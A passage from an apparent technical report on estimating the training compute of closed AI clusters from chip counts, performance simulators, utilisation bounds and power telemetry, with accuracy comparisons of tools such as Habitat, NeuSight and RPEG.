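The detailed simulators did better on single matrix multiplications. For large matrices, COCOSSim's error was about 18% and ONNXim's was about 2%. However, ONNXim was too slow to simulate a complete training step.

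Detail did not help with the full step, probably because Google keeps its TPU compiler closed. The compiler decides which data stay in the chip's fast memory and in what order the operations run, and a simulator without this information has to rely on simpler assumptions. Svedas and colleagues also could not optimise the program as the TPU compiler would, so they used the GPU version of the optimisations, assuming that the most important ones are similar for both kinds of chip.

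Their trial of the GPU simulator Accel-Sim also failed because of software problems. The compiler they used elsewhere often calls ready-made NVIDIA programs in a form that Accel-Sim could not process, so they switched to a different compiler. The new compiler produced 42 small programs from a toy language model with about 4 million parameters. They had to edit 38 of them by hand, and only 20 ran in the simulator, some for more than 15 hours. Even if all 42 had run, the simulated code would have differed from the code that a developer's cluster runs.

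### Two verdicts on SCALE-Sim

The simulator SCALE-Sim had large errors in the comparison by Svedas and colleagues, even for large matrices. Dang and colleagues, who extended the simulator, found that its cycle counts had a strong linear relationship with measured times on a TPU v4.

The two groups tested different things. Svedas and colleagues set up the simulator to resemble a TPUv3 core and compared its times with the real ones. Dang and colleagues fitted a line to convert cycles into time, which removes any constant factor. If a simulator always gave three times the correct number of cycles, its error would be 200% before fitting the line and zero afterward. Dang and colleagues' task was also easier because it excluded transfers from main memory, and they used a later TPU.

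They fitted a separate line for each of three ranges of matrix dimensions: 32 to 128, 128 to 1,024 and 1,024 to 4,096. The lines explained about 79% of the variation in measured time for the small matrices and over 97% for the others, but the overall mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 32.2%. Both results are possible because explained variation depends mostly on the longest times. Predicting 2 microseconds for a multiplication that takes 1 is an error of 100%, but it barely affects the explained variation if other multiplications take hundreds of microseconds.

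Dang and colleagues contradict themselves about medium-sized matrices, reporting the smallest errors for that range in one place and blaming it for the high MAPE in another. They do not give a separate percentage error for the third range, which matters most for a large training run.

Their statistical model for other operations did better. On sizes outside its training data, the median error was 1.8% for adding arrays and 2.6% for ReLU, a simple operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. This is good evidence that the model can extrapolate to new sizes on the same chip, but a new TPU generation would require new measurements.

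### Predicting a GPU without running on it

Two earlier tools tried to predict how long a training step would take on a GPU that the user does not have. *A Runtime-Based Computational Performance Predictor for Deep Neural Network Training* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of them, Habitat. In the paper's tests, scaling an image model's training time from an NVIDIA T4 to other GPUs by the ratio of their peak speeds gave predictions that were all at least 42.5% off, and the worst was 64.9% off. Habitat reduced the average error in these cases to 10.2%.

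Habitat times each operation on a GPU the user has, then scales it with

T_new = T_old × (D_old/D_new)^γ × (W_old/W_new)^(1−γ) × (C_old/C_new)^(1−γ).

D is memory bandwidth, W is the number of blocks of work the GPU can run at once, and C is clock speed. The exponent γ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much memory bandwidth limits the operation. Habitat calculates it from the roofline model, and it equals 0.5 at the ridge point. If memory bandwidth alone limits an operation, γ is 1, so one that takes 100 microseconds at 2 TB/s takes 60 at 3.35 TB/s.

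This scaling assumes that both GPUs run the same code. NVIDIA's libraries use different code on different GPUs for matrix multiplication and some other operations, so Habitat predicts those with small neural networks. Yu and colleagues tested five AI models on all 30 ordered pairs of six GPUs from three generations and found an average error of 11.8%. However, they had trained the neural networks, whose predictions made up 54% of the total predicted time, on measurements from all six GPUs, so the test involved new AI models and sizes but no new GPU.

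Lee and colleagues trained NeuSight, their tool based on tiles, waves and a learned utilisation, on five NVIDIA GPUs up to the A100 and tested it on others, including the H100. Its error for GPT-3 on an H100 was 2.3%. Across all the GPUs it had not been trained on, its error averaged 8.1%, with a maximum of 28.2%. When they retrained Habitat's approach on the same data, its average error on these GPUs was 724%.

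The 2.3% error comes from tests on versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, while the original has 175 billion. One of the held-out GPUs was an 80-gigabyte A100, although the training data included the 40-gigabyte version. Lee and colleagues also made nearly all their measurements in FP32, where the H100's listed peak is 67 teraFLOP/s, about 7% of its dense 16-bit peak. In a separate test of 16-bit matrix multiplication on the H100, the average error was 13%.

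NeuSight also predicted training times on servers with four A100s or H100s. The average error was 7.7%, and all 11 predicted times were too long. Reporting the direction of the errors helps here because it suggests a correction. Dividing every prediction by 1.077 would have brought all 11 within about 6% of the measured time, but only new measurements could show whether that correction works elsewhere. Lee and colleagues also forecast the time for a training step on 3,840 servers, or 30,720 H100s, but had no cluster of that size to check it on.

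### Later tests of NeuSight

Other researchers have since tested NeuSight and found much larger errors. In *PipeWeave*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used about a million measurements from 11 GPUs, mostly in the 16-bit and 8-bit formats common today. They trained NeuSight on six of the GPUs and held out the other five. Its average error for single operations was 42.6% on the training GPUs and 45.1% on the held-out ones. For complete runs of a trained language model on one held-out GPU, the average error was 34.4%.

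Mo and colleagues retrained NeuSight on 16-bit data and tested it on 703 matrix multiplications, where its error was 32.95%, hardly better than the roofline model's. NeuSight was slightly more accurate than the other tools on the A100, which was in its training data, but not on newer GPUs. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) points out that NeuSight's original test spanned only one generation, from the A100 to the H100, and did not include Blackwell.

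| Tool | Error in its developers' test | Error in later tests by others |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat | 11.8%, training steps, no GPU held out | 724%, retrained, complete AI models on held-out GPUs (Lee and colleagues) |
| NeuSight | 8.1%, complete AI models on held-out GPUs, in FP32 | 45.1%, single operations on held-out GPUs (Zhang, Cui and colleagues); 32.95%, matrix multiplications (Mo and colleagues) |
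| PipeWeave | 11.5%, single operations on held-out GPUs | 21.97%, matrix multiplications (Mo and colleagues) |

The errors in the last column come from tests that were not fully impartial, because the developers of a competing tool ran each one. They tried to be fair in some respects. For example, Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave NeuSight their own exact description of how each operation divides into pieces. The tests are also harder than the originals because they involve faster matrix units and fused operations such as FlashAttention. But the pattern is consistent enough that an outsider should expect a published error to grow when the chips, number formats and software change.

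Errors for single operations somewhat overstate the error for a whole job, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Zhang, Cui and colleagues found cases in which NeuSight's total was within 0.5% even though its predictions for the parts were poor. They also studied inference, which involves a wider range of small and irregular operations than training does. A large training run spends most of its computing time on big matrix multiplications, which should be easier to predict. But it repeats the same few operations in every layer, so an error in one of them may not cancel out.

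A GPU's design also affects how accurately its performance can be predicted. In the same tests, the roofline model's error for matrix multiplication was 11% on the H20 and 127% on the H800, two NVIDIA GPUs of the same generation. The H20 has about 15% of the H800's peak speed but 120% of its memory bandwidth, so its arithmetic units are easy to keep busy. Zhang, Cui and colleagues conclude that the roofline model overestimates the H800's performance. That can explain a 127% error only if the error is in predicted speed, because a predicted time that is too short can't be off by more than 100%.

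Short measurements on the chip itself reduce these errors. TileSight, the tool by Mo and colleagues, had an error of 12.35% on the 703 multiplications without any training data. Instead, it uses the speeds a chip sustains in small test programs, which take seconds or minutes to run. The results suggest that some constants carry over well between generations:

| GPU | Sustained share of dense 16-bit peak | Sustained share of memory bandwidth |
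|---|---|---|
| A100 | 96% | 89% |
| H200 | 94% | 88% |
| B200 | 92% | 88% |

Applying the A100's 96% to a B200 would overestimate its sustained arithmetic speed by only about 4%. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in how well the software keeps the chip supplied with work. For one very large multiplication on an H200, TileSight predicted that 82% of memory requests would find their data in the cache, but the measured share was 43% because the chip's units had gone out of sync.

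### Which extrapolations the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest when the outsider can measure the chip and only the size of the operation or cluster is new. Errors of a few per cent are realistic for single operations whose time varies smoothly with size. In the one case from Svedas and colleagues, calibrating on one number of chips and predicting the next larger number would have given compute estimates 16 to 18% too low. RAPID-LLM had a roughly similar average error of about 10% on up to 3,072 A100s. An outsider should calibrate on the largest system available and check whether the error changes with size, since a steady trend may continue on a cluster a hundred times larger.

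An outsider can reasonably extend a model to the next GPU generation if they have measured the same workload on the current one and apply the model's predicted speed-up to that measurement. An error of 15 to 20% in compute seems a fair working assumption for one generation. This assumption is based on small models and four GPUs, and on the roofline model having larger errors when the arithmetic units changed than when only the memory did. If 15% replaces the 25% uncertainty in utilisation in the earlier example, the combined error of the compute estimate falls from 35% to 29%. Predicting the time on a new GPU from its datasheet alone is much less reliable. The roofline model is typically off by about a third, and the learned tools have not stayed accurate when other people used them, so an outsider may do just as well by assuming 40% utilisation.

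Applying a model to a new family of chips requires more extrapolation, and the evidence that this works is mixed even among GPUs. Mo and colleagues applied their retrained NeuSight, which had learned from NVIDIA GPUs, to matrix multiplications on an AMD MI210. Its error was 26.4%, compared with 38.8% for the roofline model. Lee and colleagues trained a separate version on AMD GPUs, which had an error of 15.7% for training steps on the MI250. This is a weak test of extrapolation because the training data included the MI210, and they list identical specifications for the MI210 and one half of an MI250.

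A simple analytical model can give a rough estimate for TPUs without any fitting, with errors of 19 to 24%. But those errors were measured on one small TPUv3 system, and Google has released several generations since. The matrix tests on the TPU v4 do not cover complete training steps or communication, and none of these studies tested Amazon's Trainium chips. Google and Amazon both rent out their chips, so an outsider can time complete training steps on a small system and use the results to calibrate a model of a larger system. The timings include the effects of the closed compiler, so the outsider doesn't have to model it, as long as the developer uses the same compiler and a similar workload.

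## Estimating when the workload and the software are hidden

In the tests described so far, the researchers knew which workload the chips were running. An outsider studying a closed cluster does not know this, so they have to allow for everything the developer might plausibly have run.

Suppose the outsider knows that N chips with a peak speed of H ran for L seconds. The useful operations then depend on a utilisation U, which is a function of the workload w and the software s:

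C = N × L × H × U(w, s).

Many combinations of workload and software are consistent with the same chips and dates, and they lead to different utilisations. Knowing only the chips and dates therefore gives a range for C, not a single figure.

The range is narrower than the number of unknowns suggests, because the formula uses only the utilisation, which can be the same for models of different sizes. If a model with 200 billion parameters and one with 400 billion both train at 40% utilisation on the same chips, they perform the same number of operations per day, and the smaller one processes twice as many tokens. The outsider only has to consider the features of the workload that change utilisation, such as the number format, recomputation and idle time in the pipeline.

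### The upper bound, and why there is no lower one

Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so

C ≤ N × L × H.

In 90 days, 16,384 H100s can perform at most 16,384 × 7.776 × 10^6 s × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s = 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. This limit uses the dense 8-bit peak because an outsider who doesn't know the number format has to allow for the fastest one. If the run is known to have used 16-bit arithmetic, the limit is half that. The sparse peak is unnecessary because it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

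The bound holds for any workload, compiler or training method, provided the chip count, duration and peak speed are right. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check each other's large AI projects, warns that a chip designer might publish false specifications. An inspector could compare the chip with known ones, or remove its layers one by one and scan them to determine how many operations it performs per clock cycle. Anyone can rent an H100 and test it.

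The bound also covers only the chips counted. If other machines generated synthetic data for the run, the total under the European Commission's rules could be higher. The bound is usually far above the actual compute, since a 16-bit run at 30 to 50% utilisation performs only 15 to 25% of the 8-bit limit. It is most useful for showing that a cluster could not have reached a given total. For example, 640 H100s cannot perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, whatever they run.

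No equally firm lower bound exists, because chips can stand idle or do something other than training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the implementation. The Information, citing one person who had seen an internal memo, reported that xAI, which had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs, was achieving an MFU of only about 11%. A researcher at a rival company called this appallingly low, but also said that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to exceed 40%. If the 11% is an average over all of xAI's GPUs, a single large run may have had a much higher MFU, but an outsider who assumed 40% for the whole fleet would still have overestimated its useful operations by a factor of 3.6.

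A large cluster may not be training anything. Tom's Hardware reports that xAI handed its Colossus 1 cluster over to Anthropic, which uses it to run finished models (inference). An analysis it cites, by the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, found the cluster inefficient for training because it mixes about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. If every GPU gets the same share of the work, the GB200s have to wait for the others. Judging by peak speeds, that would waste only about 12% of the cluster's capacity, so the mixture must have caused other problems, or there were other reasons for the decision.

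A developer can also lie about what the chips are doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about chips that could enforce rules on their own use, describes a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre handles inference when the whole facility is actually training one model. A developer could also present the parts of one large run as several unrelated runs. An outsider could not detect either lie from the number of chips and the dates.

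A regulator checking a declared figure can avoid the problem by assuming a deliberately high utilisation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes calculating how many chip-hours the declared work can explain:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × MFU).

Suppose the developer of the 90-day run declares 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. At an MFU of 40%, this computation would take 79% of the chip-hours. At 60%, it would take 53%, and the developer would have to account for the other 47%. Assuming a high MFU makes it harder for a developer to hide a second run by claiming that its software is inefficient, but an honest developer with inefficient software would also have to explain why its run used more chip-hours than estimated.

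Recomputation is one possible reason that chips execute more operations than a developer declares. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the chips execute 1.5 × 10^25 operations for a run that the developer declares as 10^25. Recomputing the entire forward pass once would add only a third, so the developer would need to name a further cause to explain a ratio of 1.5.

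### From a list of workloads to a range

A performance model can show which utilisations between zero and 100% are plausible. The procedure has four steps:

1. List plausible combinations of model shape, text length, batch size, number format, recomputation and division across chips.
2. Calculate the memory each combination needs, and discard those that do not fit.
3. Run the performance model on the rest.
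4. Report the lowest and highest results, together with the workloads that produced them.

An outsider can use software to search for efficient ways to divide the work across chips. *RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for a fast way to run reinforcement learning on a given cluster. For 2,048 GPUs, it took five minutes to find a plan whose predicted time was within 5% of that of the best plan it found in an hour. Developers also have an incentive to find fast layouts, so an outsider could use the search results for the upper end of the range. The lower end should include less efficient layouts, since not every developer finds the best one.

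For the memory test, Besta and colleagues add each GPU's permanent storage to its peak temporary use. The sum must fit in 90% of the GPU's memory, because the software also needs some space. Their predictions of peak memory were off by 15.1% on average, so an outsider should discard only combinations that exceed the limit by a wide margin.

This illustrative example again assumes 16,384 H100s running for 90 days, which could perform 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP at the 16-bit peak. Each H100 has 80 GB of memory, of which 72 GB is usable under the 90% rule. In every case, each copy of the model is split across 128 GPUs, in 16 pipeline stages of eight GPUs each, and a batch contains 34 million tokens.

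| Candidate | Memory per GPU | Average utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Implied training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dense, 400 billion parameters, 16-bit, texts of 4,096 tokens | 49 GB | 43% | 5.5 × 10^25 | 23 trillion |
| B: like A, but with 8-bit arithmetic | 49 GB | 31% of the 8-bit peak | 7.9 × 10^25 | 33 trillion |
| C: like A, but with texts of 16,384 tokens | 159 GB | Discarded | | |
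| D: like C, but with full recomputation | 23 GB | 21% | 2.6 × 10^25 | 11 trillion |
| E: mixture-of-experts, 600 billion parameters, 40 billion active, 16-bit | Under 50 GB | 27% | 3.4 × 10^25 | 140 trillion |

Candidate A uses the factors from the earlier utilisation example: 70% chip efficiency, 64 microbatches, 15% exposed communication and 90% running time. In candidate B, the chips reach 55% of the higher 8-bit peak. Arithmetic takes less time than in A but communication takes just as long, so the chips spend a larger share of their time waiting. B still performs 45% more operations than A.

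C fails the memory test. Each GPU's share of the parameters, gradients and optimizer state takes only 13 GB, but if the chips store 34 bytes per layer for every number that represents a token, the intermediate results need another 146 GB. Recomputation solves this in D but lowers utilisation by a quarter. Because the texts are longer, each copy also has only 16 microbatches, so the pipeline is idle almost half the time. Dividing each text among several groups of chips would also make C fit. The memory test therefore rules out combinations of choices more often than it rules out a particular AI model.

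The last column in the table is the compute divided by six times the number of active parameters. The 140 trillion tokens for E are almost four times the largest count in the Commission's annex, excluding the annex's puzzling one-billion-parameter example. The outsider could therefore drop E, or consider that such a model ran for only part of the 90 days.

The range is 2.6 to 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of three, with or without E. If the performance model can also be off by ±15%, the range widens to 2.2 to 9.1 × 10^25. Neither the middle of the range nor the average of the candidates is necessarily the most likely value. Adding ten variants of A, for example, would change the average without adding any information about the run. Estimating a probability requires a judgment about how likely each candidate is. Power and other readings from the machines may rule out some candidates. Better evidence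 about the number format would be especially useful because B alone sets the upper end.

### What closed software hides

The same workload can also run faster or slower depending on the software. Svedas and colleagues record each calculated or measured running time with the chip, compiler and piece of the program it applies to, because changing any of these can change the time. An outsider may know only which chip a closed cluster uses.

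Google's closed TPU compiler manages on-chip memory, sets the order of operations, and decides which operations to fuse and how to arrange data in memory. GPU software is more open, but it often calls precompiled NVIDIA programs from the cuDNN and cuBLAS libraries. Which program is fastest depends on the size and shape of the matrices, and software often chooses by timing several on the chip.

The table shows how a wrong assumption about each hidden decision affects the compute estimate. When the predicted time is too long, the compute estimate is too low.

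| Hidden decision | Estimate too low if one wrongly assumes that | Estimate too high if one wrongly assumes that |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Every operation writes its result to main memory | The compiler fuses all neighbouring operations |
| Data layout | The chip rearranges data between operations | Data are always in the right order |
| On-chip memory | The chip fetches data from main memory for each use | All data that the chip will reuse stay on the chip |
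| Scheduling | Calculations and transfers take turns | Calculations and transfers overlap perfectly |
| Choice of program | The chip runs a generic program | The chip runs an ideal program for every matrix size |

The earlier example of a large matrix multiplication followed by an addition shows roughly how large these errors can be. The two operations take 169 microseconds separately and 139 when fused. If the compiler fuses them but the outsider assumes it does not, the predicted time is 22% too long and the compute estimate is 18% too low.

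A roofline model makes most of the assumptions in the right-hand column, while timing a program in pieces has the opposite bias. In all the GPU systems that Svedas and colleagues tested, the true time was between the two predictions. An outsider who can rent the right GPU could therefore run both methods and treat the results as limits on the effect of the software. This pattern is empirical and could fail elsewhere, for example if a developer's code is much worse than the public compiler's. Svedas and colleagues could not time pieces separately on TPUs, so the two methods do not provide limits there.

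Even a public compiler may not produce the program that a developer ran. Svedas and colleagues had to switch off some optimizations because their program format could not represent the results. These included optimizations that let chips communicate while they calculate, which matters a great deal in a large cluster. They also switched off the step in which the compiler times alternative programs, because it requires the chip itself. Large developers also write some of their own code for the most time-consuming operations, and outsiders cannot test that code.

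Software can also speed up work on the same chips after an outsider has measured their performance. In 20 comparisons using the same GPUs, AI model and amount of work, plans from RPEG ran 1.25 to 1.47 times as fast as the plans that Besta and colleagues started from. RPEG was also 1.02 to 2.48 times as fast as verl, an existing reinforcement learning system, with a median of 1.49. If an outsider calibrated on verl but the developer used software 1.49 times as fast, the compute estimate would be 33% too low. If the developer's software were 2.48 times as fast, the estimate would be 60% too low.

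Those comparisons come from RPEG's own developers and concern reinforcement learning, where better scheduling can increase speed more than it can in pre-training. A 16-bit pre-training run at 40% utilisation could be made at most 2.5 times as fast without changing the number format. Still, a calibration needs a date, because timings made with 2024 software would probably give too low an estimate for a run in 2026. The developer may also have had faster software than anyone could rent or download.

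### Why reinforcement learning breaks the usual figures

The usual utilisation figures come from pre-training, in which the chips repeat almost the same step for weeks. Reinforcement learning alternates between several kinds of work. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method, the model being trained (the actor) generates responses. A reward model scores them, a critic estimates how well each partial response will turn out, and a fixed reference model helps keep the actor from changing too much. The developer then trains the actor and the critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer method, replaces the critic with a comparison of several responses to the same prompt.

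Besta and colleagues model generation, assessment and training separately because they use the chips differently. Memory limits the speed of generation, as in the earlier 64-row example, and the chips also have to read stored data about earlier tokens. Assessment processes complete responses, so the chips can work on all the tokens in a response at once. Training adds the backward pass and the parameter update.

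The 6PD rule does not cover all the operations in reinforcement learning. If every model in PPO has P parameters, each token takes 2P operations for generation, 6P for the three assessments and 12P for training the actor and the critic, or 20P in total. GRPO with an automatic checker in place of the reward model takes 2P for generation, 2P for the reference model and 6P for training, or 10P in total. How much of this counts towards a threshold depends on the counting rules. The Commission, for example, excludes the training of helper models.

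The average utilisation depends on the time each stage takes. If stage i performs F_i operations at a utilisation of U_i, then

U = ΣF_i / Σ(F_i/U_i).

Suppose generation runs at 5%, assessment at 45% and training at 40%. For GRPO, this gives

10 / (2/0.05 + 2/0.45 + 6/0.40) = 10/59.4 = 17%.

Generation performs a fifth of the operations but takes two thirds of the time. If its utilisation were 10% instead of 5%, average utilisation would be 25% and the compute estimate would be 50% higher. Utilisation during generation tends to be higher when more responses run at once, and lower when a few very long responses leave the other chips idle. An outsider usually doesn't know how many responses run at once or how long they are.

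Developers can reduce the waiting by assessing finished responses while others are still in progress, and by starting to generate the next responses before the latest parameter update is complete. In simulations by Besta and colleagues, switching off the first technique reduced performance by 9% on average, and switching off the second reduced it by 16%. In some of their plans, the GPUs had work assigned up to 100% of the time. Besta and colleagues point out that this does not measure how much of their arithmetic capacity the GPUs used.

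### How accurately RPEG predicts reinforcement learning

RPEG's performance model needs the number of prompts per batch, the number of responses per prompt, the average lengths of both, the shape of each AI model and a description of the cluster. For each model and stage, it adds up the times for matrix multiplication, pipeline idling, communication, other operations and parameter updates. It calculates the speed of matrix multiplication from a roofline model, with a correction for small matrices. The tool then works out which stages can run at the same time and when the last one finishes.

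Besta and colleagues tested the predictions in 123 configurations on 1 to 128 GH200 GPUs. The predicted times had a mean absolute percentage error of 15.5%. The model was better at comparisons, and correctly predicted which of two configurations was faster in 95.4% of pairs. This is useful for finding the fastest layout, but a compute estimate requires the absolute time.

For a large closed run, the error would probably be greater than 15.5%. The test covered only models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and responses of 128 tokens, while reasoning models often generate thousands. Longer responses make generation more important and increase the stored data the chips have to read. The test also measured generation, assessment and training separately, so the 15.5% excludes errors in predicting how these stages overlap in a complete step. The constants came from measurements on the same type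 of system that Besta and colleagues used for the test.

Outsiders can no longer assume that reinforcement learning adds little compute to pre-training. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Outsiders should estimate the two phases separately, with a different utilisation for each. If pre-training runs at 40% and reinforcement learning at 17%, average utilisation is 38% when reinforcement learning takes a tenth of the chip-hours and 26% when it takes six tenths. Outsiders usually have to treat this share as another unknown and include its possible values in the list of candidates.

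### Accelerators other than GPUs and TPUs

Some newer AI chips differ so much from GPUs and TPUs that each architecture should arguably have its own performance model. Different designs fall short of their peak speed for different reasons, and separate models could represent the bottlenecks of each design.

This argument is convincing for memory. Groq's chips have no separate main memory, so their main-memory bandwidth in a roofline model would be zero. They read their on-chip memory at up to 150 TB/s, about 45 times the H100's main-memory bandwidth. But on-chip memory is small, so a large AI model must be split across many chips, and the links between them may become the bottleneck. A coarse performance model can represent this setup with the same kinds of parts as before, but it needs different values and a different memory test.

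FuriosaAI's chip works with tensor contractions, which extend matrix multiplication to tables with more than two dimensions. A contraction still consists of multiplications and additions, and a GPU can perform the same ones as a series of matrix multiplications. This weakens the argument that a FLOP on such a chip does more work than a FLOP on a GPU. The design can reduce how often the chip fetches data, which raises its utilisation but doesn't change the number of operations that a legal threshold counts.

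A separate argument is that AI tools for chip design and new manufacturing processes could make past trends in chip performance a poor guide to the future. That matters for forecasts, but not for estimating the compute used in a training run on existing chips.

Most of the unusual designs are also for inference. Groq, d-Matrix and FuriosaAI sell chips for running finished models, and NVIDIA's Rubin CPX handles one phase of inference while other GPUs handle the next. Taalas builds a particular AI model's parameters into the chip, which rules out training that model on it. Among the newer architectures, the main ones that can also train models are Cerebras's wafer-sized chips and SambaNova's dataflow chips. Amazon's Trainium is closer to a TPU, but calibrating a performance model for it is a higher priority than for any of these, since Anthropic already uses it on a large scale.

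Inference chips could still contribute to a training total by generating synthetic data or responses for reinforcement learning. If a developer moved the generation stage of the GRPO example to such chips, an estimate based only on the GPUs would miss a fifth of the operations, and the GPU cluster's peak speed would no longer give an upper bound for the whole run. The GPUs would do the remaining work at 41% utilisation, close to a normal pre-training figure, so their utilisation would not suggest that part of the run was elsewhere.

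## Adding power and other readings from the machines

Power readings can narrow the range of compute estimates when the workload is hidden. Every operation takes energy, whatever the size of the AI model or the division of work across chips, so a record of a cluster's power use over time provides some direct evidence of its compute. The record's usefulness depends on where someone takes the readings, whose cooperation that requires and how easily the developer could falsify them.

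### Where the readings come from

| Place | What one can read | Whose cooperation it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the building | Total power | The utility or grid operator | Includes cooling and anything else on the site |
| Rack | Power of the servers in the rack | The data centre's owner | The owner controls the meter, unless an inspector installs one |
| A chip's power cable | Rapid changes in current | The data centre's owner | Does not give average power |
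| Chip | Power, memory activity, link traffic | Whoever controls the software | Software can forge the readings |

A developer would find it hard to falsify a utility's meter readings, but they miss electricity from generators or batteries on the site. Meters in the rack are closer to the computing equipment, but their readings can include other equipment. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), one power distribution unit in the rack fed a server with eight H100s and another fed the rack's cooling door, so an inspector who added up both readings would count some cooling as computing.

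NVIDIA's monitoring software reports a chip's power draw without extra equipment. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, checked it on more than 70 GPUs and found an error of ±5%, not the ±5 watts that NVIDIA states. On a chip that draws 700 watts, that is ±35 watts. On the A100 and H100, the sensor also covers only 25% of the running time. One short program on an A100 appeared to draw anything from 80 to 200 watts, depending on when the sensor was recording. A long training run repeats the same step thousands of times, so the sampled quarter is probably representative, but averaging would not remove a sensor's constant bias.

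Deliberate falsification is a bigger concern. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator who controls the software could make up readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, list three protections: a tamper-resistant path from the sensor, a digital signature on the data, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for timing and memory signals that remain informative when an inspector can trust neither the chip nor its host computer. For traffic between machines, MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps, which read the data on the cable instead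 of the chip's counters.

An inspector can also compare power readings from different places. If the chips in a rack report much less power than expected from the rack's meter reading, one of the readings is wrong. Rahman and Tajdari checked one desktop GPU this way with a plug-in meter at the wall.

### From energy to operations

Suppose a group of chips uses E joules in t seconds. Some of that energy keeps the chips switched on, some covers the general overhead of running any job, some moves data, and the rest goes into arithmetic:

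E = (P_idle + P_overhead) × t + e_mem × B_mem + e_link × B_link + e_op × C.

P_idle and P_overhead are in watts. B_mem is the number of bytes moved to or from main memory and B_link the number sent between chips, while e_mem and e_link are the energy per byte. C is the number of operations and e_op the energy per operation. Solving for C gives the energy estimator:

C = [E − (P_idle + P_overhead) × t − e_mem × B_mem − e_link × B_link] / e_op.

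Consider an H100 that draws 650 watts. According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), an idle H100 draws 72.5 watts. The other values here are illustrative:

| | Watts |
|---|---|
| Measured power | 650 |
| Idle | −73 |
| Overhead | −57 |
| Memory: 1.5 TB/s at 40 joules per TB | −60 |
| Links: 0.1 TB/s at 100 joules per TB | −10 |
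| Left for arithmetic | 450 |

At 1.125 joules per trillion operations, 450 watts corresponds to 400 teraFLOP/s, or 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak. The subtractions magnify errors in the power reading. If the sensor reads 5% too high, all 32.5 extra watts end up in the last line, which makes the compute estimate 7% too high.

The estimator needs the energy per operation, which depends on the number format, but not the chip count, peak speed or utilisation. If a chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones at the same power, each 8-bit operation takes half the energy, and an estimator calibrated on 16-bit work would report half the true total for 8-bit work. Recomputation also uses energy, so the estimate will be too high unless the calibration allows for it.

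### Setting the constants by calibration

Idle power can be measured by recording what the machine draws when it is running no jobs. Overhead is harder to measure because a GPU cannot run a job that does no work. The usual solution is to run training workloads whose operations can be counted from the matrix sizes, then choose the values for overhead and energy per operation that minimize the estimator's errors on those workloads.

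Measuring memory traffic takes an extra step, because the chip's counter may show only how often the memory interface is active, not how many bytes it moves. An analyst can transfer a known amount of data, note the reading and calculate a conversion factor, or multiply the active time by the memory's maximum bandwidth. The second method overstates the traffic when the active interface runs below full speed.

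The constants apply to one type of chip. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) cites a comparison in which training the language model BERT took 146 kilowatt-hours on a server with four A100s and 368 on one with four RTX 8000s. An estimator calibrated on the A100s would have put the compute of the RTX 8000 run at about two and a half times the true figure.

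### Two experiments in Chicago

In 2026, a researcher at the University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory tested this kind of estimator on two machines. The first was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer that draws at most 25 watts. A script trained transformers of various shapes on randomly generated tokens, in 32-bit arithmetic. Of 26 configurations, 21 kept the GPU busy at least 80% of the time, according to the common monitoring measure rather than MFU. The researcher discarded the other five as unlike serious training.

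The researcher split the 21 workloads at random 200 times, each time using 14 for calibration and the other seven for evaluation. The mean absolute error was 4.5%, with almost no average bias. But in 59% of the splits, the prediction for at least one of the seven evaluation workloads was off by more than 10%.

The second machine had two V100 GPUs, a type that developers once used for leading models, joined by NVIDIA's fast NVLink connection. Each GPU held a full copy of the AI model and exchanged gradients with the other after every step. The experiment covered 88 workloads in 16-bit arithmetic, with ten recordings of each. As before, there were 200 random splits, each with two thirds of the workloads for calibration and one third for testing.

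| Estimator on the two V100s | Median absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear: power, memory activity and link traffic | 15.1% |
| Linear: power and memory activity | 15.1% |
| Linear: power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | 10.4% |

The neural network had two layers of 32 units. Its inputs included energy, duration, average power, both kinds of traffic and ratios between them. The network's median error was 10.4% whether it predicted the operations directly or corrected the power-only estimate. The errors were clearly larger on the bigger machine than on the Jetson, although the Jetson's 4.5% is a mean and can't be compared exactly with these medians.

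When the researcher designed workloads to mislead the estimators, the most effective approach raised the median error to about 25%. In the worst case, the estimate was 41% too low, meaning the true number of operations was 1.7 times the estimate.

### Why the extra readings did not help

Large matrix multiplications dominated the test workloads, so memory traffic probably rose and fell with the arithmetic. If each operation goes with about k bytes of traffic, the two energy terms merge:

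e_mem × k × C + e_op × C = (k × e_mem + e_op) × C.

One constant then covers both, and the power reading already contains the information the memory counter was supposed to add. *CompPow* (2026) reports a good but loose correlation between how hard a GPU's compute and memory parts work and how much power they draw, which is consistent with this explanation.

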